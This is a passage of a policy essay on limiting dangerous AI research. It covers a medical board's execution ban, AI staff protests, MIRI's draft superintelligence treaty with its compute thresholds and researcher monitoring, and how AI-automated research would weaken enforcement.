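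*Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007) reported that three executions were halted within about three weeks. In February, North Carolina adopted a new procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner for signs of undue pain, which the state medical board had just forbidden doctors to do. Three days before Allen Holman's execution, scheduled for March 9, the prison department told the court that it could not find a doctor willing to risk discipline, and the court canceled the execution.

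The board apparently achieved this without disciplining anyone. It modeled its policy on the ethics policy of the American Medical Association (AMA), but the AMA could not take away a doctor's license. According to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009), North Carolina's was the only medical board in the country to have made breaking the policy punishable.

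The threat also solved the problem of the 20 architects. The state needed only one willing doctor, so a few refusals would have made no difference. But the board put every doctor's license at risk, and nobody else could legally take a doctor's place.

The doctors' refusal was only one reason executions stopped. The UNC School of Government describes three connected disputes. Prisoners' lawyers argued that lethal injection was cruel, and that if the state used it at all, a doctor had to supervise. They also argued that the state had not properly approved its new procedure. The board's threat was so effective partly because the argument about supervision made it risky for the state to proceed without a doctor.

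The prison department sued the board and won in September 2007. The state supreme court also ruled for the department, four to three, on May 1, 2009. The majority relied on a 1909 law requiring a doctor at every execution. It reasoned that legislators must have expected the doctor to do something professional there, since it would be illogical for him to "merely occupy space," and concluded that the board had exceeded its authority. The dissenters replied that if the board had too much power, it was up to legislators to reduce it, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*.

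A 2013 law, now in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Health care professional assistance*, prohibits any state licensing board from disciplining doctors, nurses or pharmacists who assist with an execution. In 2015 legislators also dropped the requirement that a physician oversee executions. Executions had not resumed by October 2025, but the news outlet The Assembly attributes the later delay to other lawsuits, including more than 100 prisoners' claims of racial bias.

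If the law required an architect's signature, a board of AI architects could probably stop a company in the same way, at least for a while, by threatening to punish any architect who signed. The board could not reliably stop the government's own projects. If a defense department wanted a model that the profession considered too dangerous, legislators could exempt the project, as North Carolina's legislators did for executions, or let someone without a license sign.

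The board would also do better to discipline architects for approving a dangerous system than for giving advice, since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on talk therapy protects much of what licensed professionals say.

### When AI staff refuse without a license

AI workers have sometimes changed a company's plans without the backing of an organized profession. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and that June Google announced it would not renew its contract. Mittelstadt calls the company's internal protests "some cause for hope", but warns that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Organizers of a later walkout at Google said the company had retaliated against them.

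The protest had more effect on Google than on Project Maven, which other contractors continued. Google promised after the protest not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. A licensing board's rule would have covered the other contractors' engineers as well.

The largest threat to walk out came at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He returned within days. This suggests that researchers have great power over an AI company when nearly all of them agree, because it can't replace them quickly. But these employees were not trying to stop any research, and they took little personal risk, since Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. Researchers who refused to build a dangerous model would be unlikely to get such an offer, and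 it might come from a competitor that wanted them to build the same thing.

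## A proposed treaty ban on AI research

Refusing to do dangerous research achieves little if another company or country can hire someone else to do it. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Barnett and Scher, published a draft treaty meant to prevent such hiring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers think that building it too soon could cause human extinction.

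Most of the draft's fifteen articles deal with chips, training runs and relations between governments. Articles VIII and IX deal with research. They would restrict an engineer's work for her own employer in her own country, which American export law mostly doesn't restrict. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

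### What researchers would have to stop doing

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This *restricted research* includes:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- methods of spreading training across many sites, which could let developers avoid monitored facilities
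- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

An international technical body would divide restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue *controlled* research while their government monitored it and made it available for international review. *Banned* research would be illegal in every member country. Officials would decide how to classify each project, so a chip designer could not tell from the draft whether she would lose her job or only have to work under monitoring.

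The treaty would also forbid member governments to assist, encourage or share banned research. The draft's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. American courts would be reluctant to let the government ban the teaching or publishing. Scher and colleagues want each government to be responsible for preventing these activities, because a company in one country could otherwise hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third.

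Lena Ortiz, who specializes in training models with fewer chips, would have to give up her specialty if officials classed it as banned under Article VIII. The ban would apply whether she did the work for a military laboratory in Beijing, a chatbot company in Shanghai or a university in California. Whether Section 744.6, the American rule on helping foreign weapons programs and spy agencies, applies to her work depends on whom she does it for and why.

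Words like "significantly" and "dramatically" leave many cases unclear. Suppose a professor finds a way to train a model that recognizes crop diseases from fewer pictures. Her project has a specific, harmless use, but the same method might make general-purpose models cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues propose having officials answer researchers' questions and keep the definitions up to date. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds that researchers in sensitive areas could register their plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations. But he admits that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to.

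Frequent updates would also make the law less predictable. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would let the head of the international agency change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk, so a lawful project could become illegal overnight. The change would last 30 days unless the agency's council extended it.

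The treaty could ban or allow safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. Some safety researchers would rather keep building stronger models under close control and use them to speed up safety work. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem quickly, so the plan would be an irresponsible gamble. This argument supports banning the stronger models, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular safety method is legal.

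Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate to the violation and heavy enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

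Article IX also requires a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but it does not guarantee that researchers who report them will go unpunished. J. Reece Roth, the professor convicted over his drone research, exposed his own violation by asking for a license. A researcher who knew of his case might keep a discovery secret.

### Why limiting chips is not enough

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a 16-chip cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

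These limits would become less effective as researchers found better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After five years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 243. The table applies the same rate to a model that initially needs 10^24 operations. The last column assumes that each H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, that the cluster achieves half that speed, and that memory is not a problem.

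| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 × 10^21 | 4 years |
| 1 | 333 × 10^21 | 16 months |
| 2 | 111 × 10^21 | 5 months |
| 3 | 37 × 10^21 | 54 days |
| 4 | 12 × 10^21 | 18 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 6 days |

By the fifth year, a developer could train the model in under a week on an unmonitored cluster, and the run would be too small to need approval. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

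The threefold annual rate may be too low. *The Closing Window* gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and MIRI published an analysis in December 2025 supporting the top figure for developers catching up with abilities others had already reached. A model at the ban's limit would drop below the monitoring threshold in a little over four years at a threefold rate, but in less than 14 months at a 60-fold rate.

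However, the historical rate comes from a period when researchers could use as many chips as they could afford. Chip limits would also slow the search for better methods, because some of the most important ones work differently at large scale, so researchers cannot test them properly on a small cluster. But Scher also cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Researchers could have done that work in a cluster half the size of the largest one the draft leaves unmonitored.

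A research ban could make a large difference if most people obeyed it. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If it fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, five years under the ban would bring as much progress as six months without it, and the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 instead of 243. The reduction would probably be larger than 1.7, because the people who continued the research might include well-funded government teams, and a small group can concentrate on the most promising ideas.

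### How many people the ban would have to reach

Monitoring researchers is more practical if few of them are critical to frontier AI. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that this group probably numbers in the hundreds. Their only specific evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's opinion about how many people could lead such a project, and many more could contribute to one.

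They next estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors named in publications about six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough information for a count. Contributor lists are imprecise because they can include people who played a small part, but the estimate is probably good enough to show that the group is in the thousands.

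Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the most relevant chip companies. Scher and colleagues think several million people, or even tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, partly because 4.8 million people have taken a popular online course in machine learning.

The smallest group matters most at first, but a long ban would have to cover more people. If a government barred the leading 500 researchers from frontier work, a secret project could recruit from the next few thousand and give them time to learn. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate.

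### Interviews, job records and auditors

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics. American and Chinese officials could interview those researchers, as well as anyone who had worked on restricted topics. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also monitor where these people worked and place permanent auditors in organizations such as former AI developers.

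Article IX of the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November draft omits whereabouts, but it lists monitoring methods only as examples, so officials could still add location tracking. They would have a reason to, because a researcher could undermine the ban by moving to a country that refused to cooperate.

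Job records would be most useful for spotting a large secret program, since many experts would leave their companies without appearing to take new jobs. They would be much less useful for finding a programmer who kept her job at a bank and worked on training methods at night.

Neither version limits how long a former researcher would be monitored. A time limit like the one in Australia's permit law would have to be longer here, because a halt in research would keep old knowledge useful for longer.

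### Why most people under suspicion would be innocent

A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to find violators by checking everyone. Suppose inspectors monitor 70,000 people, 70 of whom are secretly doing banned research. The inspectors flag 90 percent of the violators and 5 percent of everyone else. The table compares this group with one of 500 people that includes five violators.

| | 70,000 people | 500 people |
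|---|---|---|
| Violators | 70 | 5 |
| Violators flagged | 63 | 4.5 |
| Innocent people flagged | 3,497 | 25 |
| Total flagged | 3,560 | 29 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 15% |

In the large group, more than 98 percent of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. The check is fairly accurate, but there are so many innocent people that even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

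Flags are more often correct in the smaller group because violators are ten times as common there. If only one person in 1,000 were a violator, as in the large group, fewer than 2 percent of the flags would be correct in the smaller group too. Inspectors would still have far fewer cases to investigate, but to make each flag more reliable, they would have to know which people were more likely to break the rule.

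Inspectors could run a second check on everyone they flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's mistakes, it would leave 57 violators and 175 innocent people, so about a quarter of the remaining suspects would be guilty. But the mistakes would probably be related, since someone who seems evasive in one interview because she is nervous will probably seem evasive in the next.

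Repeating the checks every year would also affect more innocent people. If each check wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent researchers, and the errors were independent from year to year, about 40 percent would be flagged at least once in ten years. Like the investigations of scientists with ties to China, these inquiries could lead researchers to avoid lawful work that is close to what the treaty bans.

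These drawbacks are part of a broader objection that the treaty would help governments control their citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could misuse a system for tracking researchers, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards.

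Their comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely without a treaty. Even if the comparison is right, a government could use the interviews against an individual researcher for another purpose, such as questioning a political critic. In his later paper, Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research as risks of careless implementation. He considers whistleblowing one of the least intrusive methods.

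### Small secret teams

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They concede that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware might escape detection. Their draft relies heavily on insiders to report such work. Article X would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum.

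Whistleblowing works much better against large projects. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of 200 people reports it is about 98 percent. For a team of ten, the chance is only 18 percent. The leaders of a small team can also choose people they trust.

Paying whistleblowers might encourage more reports. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues warn, however, that governments might see rewards under the treaty as paying citizens to betray their country.

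Countries could also demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Under the draft, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the treaty's Executive Council approved the visit. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, but no country has ever demanded one.

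A team that escaped detection would still need many chips to turn its method into a powerful model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods nobody had published before the ban. A team that tried its secret method on those clusters would risk exposing its research. A government could avoid the inspectors by using its own hidden data center, and Scher considers such data centers the hardest problem for a research ban.

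### Researchers who lose their jobs

A ban would put some specialists out of work, though AI companies could still employ people to run existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest incentives like the grants to Soviet weapons scientists, but Articles VIII and IX do not require governments to pay anyone.

Unemployed researchers might move to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues hope that pressure from the United States and China would leave few such countries. The draft treaty allows members to respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, military force, but it doesn't expressly require them to punish their citizens for research done abroad. The United States could do so, as it already does under section 744.6, but a country that applied its ban only at home would lose control of a researcher once she left.

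Negotiations would also probably take months or years, and researchers who expected a ban could leave before it took effect.

### When AI does the research

Articles VIII and IX work best if human experts are essential and hard to replace. Scher and colleagues wrote in their draft that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence through their own work, but that judgment already looks out of date.

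In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was doing. Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

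Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how far each kind of task was automated. A model may misjudge how much supervision its work needed, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, unless the rating method changed.

Newer figures come from METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR roughly guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the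 acceleration.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. But if the central figures are right, AI caused about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and that 0.7 is a little under two-fifths of the current pace.

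If Anthropic's staff stopped work, much of the work Claude leads would stop too, because people still set its goals and supervise the results. A ban on human researchers would therefore probably still slow the company sharply in December 2026.

The ban would be less effective against a secret team that used AI to do much of its research. Suppose ten researchers with a capable model can do work that once took 100 people. If each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 100 would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, while a team of ten would have an 18 percent chance. Inspectors would also have fewer suspicious job changes to notice. The number of people critical to frontier AI, estimated to be in the hundreds, could shrink, but that wouldn't make the ban easier to enforce if AI also enabled more people to do the work.

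The law could still hold a person responsible for research she told an AI to do. If she asked a model to search overnight for more efficient training methods, a court could treat her as the researcher. But the evidence would be on the computer that ran the model, and an interviewer might learn nothing if she lied.

Scher thinks automation would make enforcement easier in one respect, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could use software to screen a model's reasoning and code for banned research without recording anyone's private life. But they could do this only on chips they knew about, and AI systems are easy to copy and hard to find. Once AI can do the research without human experts, a secret project needs only computing power.

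Developers may use 10,000 or more chips to train a frontier model, but a small cluster can run it. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so someone could run a model of that size on a cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If the model could do frontier research, its owner could use it as a research assistant, and inspectors could not interview it as they could a human researcher.

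Governments could try to prevent this by banning the training of models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data and capping its scores on tests of AI research. Such a rule would come too late for models that already exist, and there is no reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

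Some AI developers also want governments to prepare. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists or co-founders from Google and OpenAI. If governments wait to act until AI can do the research unaided, they will have to control every computer that can run such a model, and a list of a few thousand researchers will be of little use.
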